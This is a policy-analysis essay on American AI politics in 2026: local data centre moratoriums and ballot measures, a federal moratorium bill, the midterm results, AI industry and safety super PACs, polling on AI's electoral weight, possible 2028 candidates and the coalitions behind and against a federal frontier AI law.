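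Hochul's record shows that a governor feels much more pressure over data centres than over AI models. She had refused to sign New York's RAISE Act until legislators removed its ban on releasing dangerous models. She then imposed the first statewide pause on large data centres less than four months before an election. The pause may also have been more acceptable to her because it was temporary and so easier to reverse than a statutory ban.

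### The 41 contests of 3 November

Bonatesta (2026) lists every contest in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a report for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrictions or opposition, approved** | **27** | |
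| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Voter approval for large developments | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
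| **Supportive proposals, rejected** | **13** | |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning for industrial use | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Permission to build in a particular area | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments, including data centres.

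The score of 40 to 1 overstates how united the country is. Nine of the 40 measures had no legal force, and four concerned plots of land in a single town. Opponents often put measures on the ballot by collecting signatures, so votes tend to happen where opponents are already organised. Even so, statewide polling in Ohio in October found that 71 per cent of residents favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

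Support for restrictions does not follow party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the webinar that Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions had voted similarly. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, has said he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wants a statewide one. This bipartisan support matters for federal rules on frontier AI because few issues that hurt AI companies have so many Republican voters behind them.

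### Less computing power

Opponents of data centres could slow frontier AI even if they never mention it. Developers need enormous amounts of computing to train their best models, and the chips need buildings and electricity. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*, report that new governors have promised to stop or pause construction in states with about two fifths of planned US capacity. Two days after the election, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4 per cent. Investors evidently thought the threat was serious, though they were also reacting to the prospect of tighter regulation generally.

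Suppose developers planned to double their computing capacity in a year, and the governors stopped 40 per cent of the new capacity. If none of it moved elsewhere and building continued at the slower pace, developers would reach the planned total after 20 months, eight months late. The real delay would probably be shorter. Hinojosa's pause would apply only to new permits, so builders could finish sites that already have them. Companies could also move projects to other states, or reserve scarce chips for training and let customers wait.

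A long delay in data centre construction would give legislators more time to regulate frontier AI, but would not itself require developers to test models or report accidents. Many state moratorium bills define their targets by electricity use. Among the stricter bills, Virginia's threshold is 1 megawatt and South Dakota's is 50 megawatts, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York. Such thresholds can cover sites used for photo storage, and a moratorium on new sites would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in an existing building.

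### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

One federal proposal tries to turn anger about buildings into rules on models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* and its House counterpart in 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country until Congress had passed laws that met three sets of conditions:

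1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity".
2. Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses.
3. New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and get the consent of the communities affected.

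The moratorium would end only when one of those laws expressly ended it. The Commerce Secretary would have to ban exports of AI chips for data centres in countries without comparable laws, to discourage companies from building abroad instead.

The bill is therefore a bargaining device. AI companies now benefit when Congress does nothing, but under a moratorium they would need Congress to act before they could build again. The first condition is also stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act, because developers would need permission for every release. But the bill names no agency to give that permission and sets no test for it, leaving those difficult details to a later Congress. S&amp;P Global (2026) thought the bill's breadth and vagueness suggested "theatrics". When the sponsors announced it in March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026),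 an Associated Press story, called it unlikely to advance in either chamber.

The bill's prospects in the House have improved since the midterms. On 17 November, several members and two members-elect called for its passage at a press conference hosted by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. They included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. A Senate filibuster or a presidential veto could still block the bill.

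The arguments at that event suggested that the safety condition might not survive. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy prices, the grid, dirty air and water, and people's health. McGovern did accuse the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". If Democrats have to compromise, they will find it easier to drop pre-release approval than the promise on electricity bills, because the promise is the part their voters have heard about.

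The bill's sponsors seem to have been worried about AI safety already and to be using data centres to win support for it, so the bill doesn't show that data centres lead politicians to AI safety. Sanders also wants to ban superintelligence, and the bill's findings open with warnings from the heads of AI companies and from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who put the chance of AI wiping people out at 10 to 20 per cent.

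Josh Hawley is a similar case. After the midterms he urged his fellow Republicans to back a data centre moratorium, and he is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on testing frontier models in September 2025, five months before their bill to make data centres supply their own power. The same legislators back both causes, but the clearest examples took up AI models before data centres.

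### Recruiting from local groups

More than 800 local groups have members who know how to read a planning application, fill a hearing and put pressure on a councillor. Once a dispute ends, a national organisation could ask them to work on another issue. The Climate Emergency Fund, which finances climate activists, has already put half its money towards these groups, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*, a summary of a Guardian commentary. But a climate funder will mostly recruit for climate campaigns. Environmental groups made up about a third of the signatories of July's open letter on the Hugging Face incident, so some of their leaders are willing to work on frontier AI, but there is little sign yet that their local members are.

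The American movement against nuclear power is a partly encouraging precedent. In the 1970s activists fought individual power stations, such as Seabrook in New Hampshire. Many of them later joined the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons, a different and much more distant issue. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the freeze never became law. Local campaigns can supply people for a national one, but that campaign still faces the same veto points.

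### What would satisfy the opponents

Many opponents would probably accept a data centre on better terms, or one in another county. Hinojosa's conditions for lifting her moratorium cover union labour, secret agreements, household bills, subsidies, water and local consent. Warnock's conditions cover bills, pollution, noise and secrecy. A company could meet nearly all of these conditions without changing its models.

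Companies can also pay to ease opposition. Hochul's plan for community payments would give towns a reason to accept data centres. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a Senate bill to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need, and President Trump said he would have signed it. Trump opposes rules on frontier AI, so he probably sees a law on electricity costs as a way to calm voters while building continues. Developers who don't want to pay or move can sue towns that refuse them, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that some have begun to win.

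Mamo had heard the anger over data centres himself, but he opposed a national ban because some regions are looking for economic development. A project blocked by a moratorium in Ohio may therefore move to a town that welcomes it.

The focus groups are the best reason to doubt that money alone would end local opposition. Someone who thinks a data centre is soulless, or a tool for watching her, won't change her mind because her bill falls by $10 a month. Persily also thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. A survey experiment could show how many people think this way. Researchers would describe a proposed data centre and randomly vary whether it lowered local bills, stood 50 miles away or belonged to a company that had accepted outside safety audits. If lower bills removed most of the opposition, the opposition would add little support for frontier rules.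 If the audits reduced opposition too, campaigners would have evidence that some residents care about what happens inside the building.

### How to tell whether the anger has spread

Overlap between opponents of data centres and supporters of AI rules is weak evidence by itself, because most Americans already favour such rules. Researchers would need to show that a dispute over a data centre made people care more about frontier models. They could survey residents before and after a dispute, and do the same in towns the developer considered but did not choose. The surveys should ask people to rank frontier safety against other issues. In Cygnal's post-election poll, respondents put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, but only 1 per cent said AI had driven their vote.

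For legislators, it matters most whether opposition to data centres came before support for frontier safety rules. Newsweek scores members of Congress separately on the two issues. A researcher could take members who opposed data centres in 2026 but had no record on frontier safety, and see how many sponsor or vote for frontier bills in 2027, compared with similar colleagues from the same party. New York would be a poor place to look for this pattern, because its legislature voted to ban unsafe releases a year before it voted to pause data centres. Ohio and Texas would be better, since neither has a frontier safety law and voters in both have made data centres hard for politicians to ignore.

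## AI as an election issue in 2026 and 2028

Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on 3 November, ending long Republican control of all three, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Their party took both chambers of Congress the same day. The results are consistent with voters having turned against AI, as many reporters and campaigners concluded, but they would look much the same if voters had been angry about prices and the Iran war and had hardly thought about AI.

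### Decisive, wedge and background issues

An issue is decisive if it changes who wins. A wedge issue splits a party's own voters, so the other party can win some of them over by raising it. A background issue influences the campaign, and perhaps what candidates promise, but few people choose a candidate because of it.

Suppose 1 per cent of voters choose on AI alone and would otherwise have divided evenly. If they split 70 to 30 for the candidate who wants stricter rules, that candidate leads by 40 points among them, which moves the margin in the whole race by 0.4 percentage points. If 10 per cent of voters choose on AI and split the same way, the margin moves by 4 points.

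In 2024, a shift of 0.4 points in the margin toward the losing candidate would have reversed the Senate races in Pennsylvania and Michigan, which were decided by 0.2 and 0.3 points, and the House race in Iowa's 1st District, which Mariannette Miller-Meeks won by 799 votes. It would not have changed any state in the presidential election. A shift of 4 points would also have re-elected Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost in Ohio by 3.6 points, and would have reversed the presidential election by flipping every swing state except Arizona.

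In 2026, a 0.4-point shift was most likely to matter in the House races in Michigan's 4th, California's 34th, Montana's 1st and Arizona's 1st districts. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed all four as too close to call the morning after the vote, though some may just have been slow to count.

The calculation depends heavily on assuming an even split. If most people who vote on AI are loyal Democrats, the shift nearly disappears, because they would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

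### Two networks with opposite aims

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI’s Future* adds Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and the search company Perplexity. In July, Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) described the group's aim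 as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to oppose Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money goes to elections. Frontier developers or their executives thus helped fund both sides, the kind of division among companies that Culpepper thinks governments can exploit.

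Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The method is to raise a very large fund, spend some of it against a few hostile candidates, and reward friendly ones in both parties. Most of its influence is on legislators in races the network never enters, because they worry that they could be targeted next.

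The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, by White's count. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate in New York. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

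Sledge's explanation is that the networks noticed how unpopular AI had become and tried to avoid attention. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a simpler use of safe-seat spending in the case of Fairshake. Spending small amounts on candidates who are certain to win buys goodwill and produces an impressive success rate. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

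Both networks' television and digital advertisements "largely avoided the very issue they're trying to influence", according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). This was prudent for Leading the Future, since most voters disagree with it. Public First's choice is more informative because it held the popular position. Its strategists presumably thought other subjects would win more votes for the candidates they liked. But the networks spent most of their money in primaries, many of them before the Hugging Face break-in, so their choice reflects what voters cared about in the spring better than in November.

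### New York and South Carolina

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act. Its early advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software for immigration enforcement. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, but he came second to Micah Lasher.

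Bores's defeat could discourage state legislators from sponsoring AI bills, because he had written a law that developers disliked and then became the target of a multimillion-dollar campaign. But he had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and voters did not choose an opponent of regulation, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. One observer quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took Leading the Future's lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat.

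The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator, Darline Graham, by Stan's figures, or about $4.1 million by White's. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews's advertisements accused Graham of caring more about promoting the president's data centre than about people's living costs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Andrews won, in a state that had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1998.

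The industry's spending clearly failed. It is less clear that Graham lost because of AI, because Andrews used the data centre to make a point about prices and loyalty to an unpopular president. Voters could agree with all of her advertisements without having a view on AI models.

### Candidates who campaigned on AI rules

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's open Senate seat, went further on AI than any other candidate. He proposed a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, and he called AI the most important issue of the election, tying it to jobs and the cost of living. His opponent, Mike Rogers, had just over $1 million in support from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group. But Rogers had lost a Michigan Senate race in 2024, a better year for Republicans, so El-Sayed might have won without campaigning on AI.

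Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's broad AI law, unseated Gabe Evans in the state's 8th District. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and a super PAC financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. Evans had won the seat by less than a point in 2024, so almost any swing to the Democrats would have unseated him. Matt Little, who wants a national ban on data centre construction, was winning or had won in Minnesota's 2nd District by the next morning, according to *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026).

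Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the House in San Francisco. No Republican has won there for about fifty years, so his race could not show whether AI rules attract swing voters. He matters more as a potential legislator, because few members of Congress have negotiated an AI law with the companies it binds.

Supporters of regulation lost some races. Public First's network spent $960,000 backing Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in his primary, but he lost in November in a district his party had redrawn in its own favor. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them.

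In the most instructive campaign, Democratic groups ran advertisements in the autumn of 2026 against Republican incumbents in swing districts over the House's 2025 vote for the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Hardly anyone had noticed the vote at the time. Some of the incumbents lost their seats, in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Curi calls this a winning strategy. Nobody has shown that the advertisements changed a result, but incumbents could see from them that an opponent can find an obscure vote on AI and use it against them. V. O. Key thought politicians feared latent opinion for that reason.

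### What voters told pollsters

Pollsters got wildly different answers about how much AI mattered, mostly because they asked different questions.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1 per cent chose AI, the lowest of all the options |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3 per cent chose AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll | How much did AI data centres matter to your vote? | A majority called them crucial or a major factor |

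Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports both NBC results. *Tech Insider*, from the privacy group EPIC, relays a headline saying that 56 per cent of voters cited AI in their vote. If 56 per cent had chosen on AI and split 70 to 30, the margin would have moved by about 22 points. In the August survey in Cygnal's *Poll* (2026), Democrats led by only 7 points with all issues combined. Most people who called data centres a major factor must therefore have been voting for the same party anyway, or agreeing that data centres were one more issue that mattered.

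Cygnal's 1 per cent figure is better evidence of what decided votes, because respondents had to choose AI over every other issue. But it can miss some of AI's influence. Voters worry about data centres mainly because of electricity prices, as Reason points out, and a voter furious about her electricity bill may tell Cygnal that the cost of living drove her vote.

Yet the same respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, as well as on health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills. The two findings are compatible because respondents can support a crackdown in a survey without having to trade it off against other priorities. Politicians can therefore expect applause for attacking AI companies and little punishment for leaving them alone, as has often been the case with drug pricing.

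Surveys also suggest that Democrats now have an advantage on data centres. A Hart Research exit poll gave them a 21-point lead on the subject among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the campaign group that publicised the poll, has an interest in that result. In July, half of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. If the Hart poll is roughly right, data centres have begun to give some of them a reason to choose a party. Frontier safety probably has not given them one. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI and found the parties close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres.

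### AI or a general swing

Press accounts gave AI a substantial role in the 2026 midterm result. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes the result as a revolt against data centres, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democrats' win partly to voter anger over them. Smith notes, however, that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign.

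Newsweek offers what looks like the best statistical support for a backlash, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many Republicans were AI "boosters" to begin with. Its scorecard gave that label to 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published. If 80 per cent of Republicans in vulnerable seats were boosters, about 12 of any 15 losers would be boosters even if nobody had voted on AI. At least five of the 13, including Evans and Miller-Meeks, had won in 2024 by less than 2 points.

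The size of the swing is the main difficulty. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where the party had not won since 1932. The incumbent, Roger Marshall, lost even though he had said he would support local moratoriums on data centres and AI groups had spent only $81,000 there to help him. Whatever defeated Marshall probably affected the result in South Carolina too.

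Elon Musk was the election's largest donor, giving more than $400 million, and Democrats campaigned against him. So some of what looks like hostility to AI may be hostility to Musk, or to technology billionaires in general. That hostility had limits, though, since a proposed wealth tax on Californian billionaires was heading for defeat the morning after the election.

A fairer test would measure how far each Republican's margin moved between 2024 and 2026. If an AI booster won by 5 points in 2024 and lost by 4 in 2026, the margin moved by 9 points. If similar districts moved 8 points the same way, only 1 point could be due to AI and everything else specific to that race. Researchers could then check whether this remaining loss was larger for boosters than for sceptics. A difference might still reflect other ways the two groups differ, such as loyalty to the president. Campaigns could get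 clearer evidence by running AI advertisements in randomly chosen media markets and comparing the results with those in other markets.

The closest available comparison is an analysis of advertising cited by Reason magazine, in which Democrats who emphasised data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. This counts against the backlash theory. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with nothing to attack. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new subject.

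### How an issue changes policy without changing votes

Reason's suggestion implies that election results can understate an issue's power. Suppose a governor would lose 3 points by supporting data centres. If he changes sides before the election, he avoids that loss, and a pollster later finds that the issue changed no votes, even though it changed the state's policy.

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had generally supported data centres until his Republican opponent criticised him for being too kind to technology firms. He then signed an executive order restricting them, according to Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, and won re-election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas made a similar shift and lost, perhaps because he acted too late or because Texans had other complaints. Mamo, the Democratic adviser, took both shifts as signs of public resistance, though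 he had not seen either governor's private polling.

The 1 per cent figure should therefore give frontier developers little comfort. The super PACs' influence also depends on legislators fearing them, and legislators have less reason to do so than they did a year ago. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future's donors can easily give more, but a legislator who votes for an audit law in 2027 can point to Andrews, who won despite nearly $5 million of opposing AI money.

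The governors changed their policies on construction, but there is much less evidence that the midterms led any politician to change position on frontier models, which is also politically harder. Restricting construction pleases nearby residents whom a governor can meet, whereas few voters would notice if a congressman switched to supporting outside audits.

### Two readings of the result

Safety campaigners claimed a mandate. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Curi that the country had "just witnessed" an "AI earthquake" and that voters wanted rules for AI and data centres. Bores said AI had made its debut as the biggest issue in American politics. Neither is neutral, since Carson helped to found Public First and Bores wrote one of the laws at stake. The evidence supports Carson on data centres, whose opponents won almost every local vote, and polls support him on rules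 for AI. But no ballot measure asked about frontier models, and Bores's claim is hard to reconcile with any poll that made people rank the issues.

Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, were more cautious. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, separates AI's role in the campaign from its effect on votes and from the effect of the results on policy. The distinction is sensible, since AI could matter a great deal to policy while deciding few votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects new members to want heavy-handed rules and the president to veto them. He sees an opening for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Cato favours light regulation whoever wins elections, but Londono is right that a bill needs either Trump's signature or enough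 Republican votes to override his veto. However, his argument is about what can pass before 2029, and it gives no reason to think a light-touch law would satisfy voters.

The two camps could agree on most of the facts and still disagree about whether to accept a weak federal law in 2027. Campaigners who expect AI to matter more to voters in 2028 should hold out for a stricter law, especially if the weak one would override state laws. Those who think AI's importance to voters peaked in November should accept the weak law. A developer that expects a stricter law in 2029 has good reason to want a mild one now. Neither side has long to decide. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected only a brief window for policy between the midterms and the start of the presidential primaries.

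### What candidates have said for 2028

An issue that few voters care about can matter more in a primary than in a general election. Primary candidates all belong to the same party, so voters must choose on something other than party, and a large field divides the vote. If the leader has 24 per cent and the runner-up 22, a group of 3 per cent that votes together can put the runner-up ahead.

Several possible candidates already have a record on AI:

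| Possible candidate | Record or statement |
|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff, Democrat | Attacked technology leaders on election night for digging bunkers while they warn of extinction |
| Gavin Newsom, Democrat | Vetoed SB 1047, then signed the milder SB 53 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Democrat | Proposed halting data centres until Congress requires approval of AI products |
| JB Pritzker, Democrat | Signed Illinois's law requiring outside audits |
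| Josh Shapiro, Democrat | Moved from supporting data centres to restricting them |
| JD Vance, Republican | Said in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future |
| Josh Hawley, Republican | Co-wrote a bill on testing frontier models and wants a data centre moratorium |
| Ron DeSantis, Republican | Proposed state AI rules as governor of Florida and opposed federal preemption |

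AI is unlikely to split Democratic primary voters, because no serious candidate will want to defend the industry. The candidates will compete over who is toughest, and the easiest promises to make are about jobs and electricity bills. Newsom is the most vulnerable, since a rival can ask him why he vetoed the stricter AI bill. The New York primary, where the best-known author of an AI safety law lost to a candidate who had adopted the same cause, suggests how such a contest could go.

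The Republican contest could be more revealing. Trump dismisses the danger from AI as a hoax, while most Republican voters want more regulation. For now, the split is mainly between the party's voters and its leaders. AI would become a true wedge issue if Republicans who trust the president on it came to oppose those who don't. A candidate, most obviously Hawley, could bring that about by attacking Vance on AI.

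One small precedent is Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom the White House pressed to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, campaigned against AI super PACs and technology oligarchs, and in June won his race for the state Senate. A presidential candidate would face a much harder test, because Trump could endorse a rival and Republican primary voters usually listen to him.

Voters will also have to distinguish slogans from commitments. Ossoff's remarks about bunkers and extinction brought AI risk to a national audience but did not commit him to any law. A pledge to sign a bill that lets officials block a dangerous release would be harder for him or anyone else to abandon after winning.

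## Coalitions across parties and constituencies

Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley both want to restrain AI companies, and so do many unions, parents and pastors. No single group is large enough to get a strict frontier AI law past a filibuster and a veto, so supporters need a coalition with members in both parties.

A coalition can form around a shared goal or a shared opponent. Members who share a goal want the same law, though often for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Members who share only an opponent dislike the same companies but want different laws.

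The difference matters little when a coalition only has to stop something. The governors, musicians and child safety groups behind the Senate's 99–1 vote never had to agree on a rule of their own. To pass a law, a coalition has to agree on a text, and an opponent can then offer one member what that member wants. Suppose AI companies would accept strict age checks for chatbots if Congress dropped outside audits of frontier models. A parents' group that had joined to protect children would be sensible to take the offer, and the coalition would lose the members legislators find hardest to refuse.

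### What each group wants

The table separates a frontier law that leaves state laws alone from one that overrides them. "Trade away" means the group would probably give up the frontier law to get its own demand.

| Constituency | Main demands | If state laws stay | If it overrides state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' groups | Age checks, safer chatbots, the right to sue | Trade away | Oppose, if child safety laws are at risk |
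| Unions | A say over AI at work, protection from layoffs | Accept | Oppose |
| Artists | Consent and payment for the use of their work in training | Trade away | Oppose, if training-data laws are at risk |
| Churches | Human dignity, protection of children, human control of weapons | Accept | Divided |
| Local opponents of data centres | Lower bills, less noise, local control over building | Trade away | Mostly indifferent |
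| Populist conservatives | Protection of families, weaker technology companies, state authority | Accept, with doubts about new agencies | Oppose |
| Progressives | Limits on corporate power, civil rights, workers' rights | Accept | Oppose |
| People worried about catastrophe | Outside tests, power to block releases, sometimes a ban on superintelligence | Accept | Divided |

These are rough judgements. The evidence is strongest for unions and safety groups, which have taken public positions on actual bills, and weakest for artists and churches. None of these groups has an obvious reason to oppose a law just because it covers only frontier models. But parents' groups and opponents of data centres, who have won the most so far, have other priorities.

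One conservative group shows how narrow an ally's interest can be. The Daily Signal's *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026) describes the March launch of the Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million in its first year on protecting children from AI. Its poll found that 81 per cent of voters supported guardrails "to protect consumers and children", a question that leaves out catastrophic risk. In the autumn the group supported Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race against Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted to ban superintelligence. The group probably cared about child safety and electing Republicans, and not enough about a superintelligence ban to cross party lines. That explanation fits its founding aims better than "pro-AI", its label in election coverage.

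### Attempts to unite them

The broadest joint declaration is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed. More than 100,000 people later added their names.

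Bannon and Rice could agree on the statement partly because it is short. It doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how public support would be measured or which agency would enforce the ban. The statement showed that people from both parties would sign a very strict demand, and it gave politicians a ready-made position. Sanders and El-Sayed have since proposed bans of their own, though both might have done so without it.

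In March 2026 many of the same people signed a longer Pro-Human AI Declaration, which kept the demand about superintelligence and added others on children, concentrated power, personal liberty and companies' legal liability. A longer list gives more groups a reason to sign, but it doesn't show which demands they would drop first in a negotiation. July's open letter on the Hugging Face break-in had the same weakness, since its signatories endorsed no bill.

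The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, tried to build an electoral coalition. It launched before New York's June primary with about $5 million and support from technology workers and unions, according to Slashdot's *New Super PAC Aims to Rally Tech Workers to Help Limit AI*. In *Who we are*, the group promises a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives, but does not mention conservatives. One of its two leaders, the progressive organiser Shaunna Thomas, spoke of stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector", as Blavity reported. Few Republicans could join on those terms. In its first test, the group planned to advertise for Alex Bores, who lost his primary. It may still help unions and safety researchers work together, but both already had Democratic allies.

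### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft was a harder test because it asked these groups to accept a specific bargain. Large frontier developers would have to submit to outside audits, and for three years states could not regulate how companies develop models. The two sponsors argued that an AI law would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

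Hardly anyone except the draft's sponsors accepted the whole bargain. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours. They were already organised, because this was Congress's third attempt in about a year to override state AI laws. After the 99–1 vote, supporters of preemption had tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again.

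Unions opposed the bill because it would restrict state regulation of AI. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but opposed any preemption of state rules on its development or use, according to MeriTalk. A year earlier, AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* took the same position on behalf of 63 unions with 15 million members. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. The draft did offer workers a federal research hub to study AI's effect on jobs, but the hub wouldn't stop employers from replacing workers, as a state law might.

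The safety groups' refusal is more surprising, since outside audits were one of their aims. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI defended the audits but wanted states to keep leading on AI protections, the Washington Examiner reported. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". The bill would have given their groups federal audits but removed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which its sponsors said it would "federalize". Supporting it would also have meant breaking with the allies who had helped them defeat preemption in the Senate.

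Industry had the opposite complaint, with the trade group NetChoice objecting that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Among Republicans, Chip Roy rejected preemption outright, while Erin Houchin, an Indiana co-sponsor, defended it on the grounds that fifty different state laws would leave the country behind China. Under the bargain, safety groups would thus give up state laws without gaining the support of the Republicans or the president in return.

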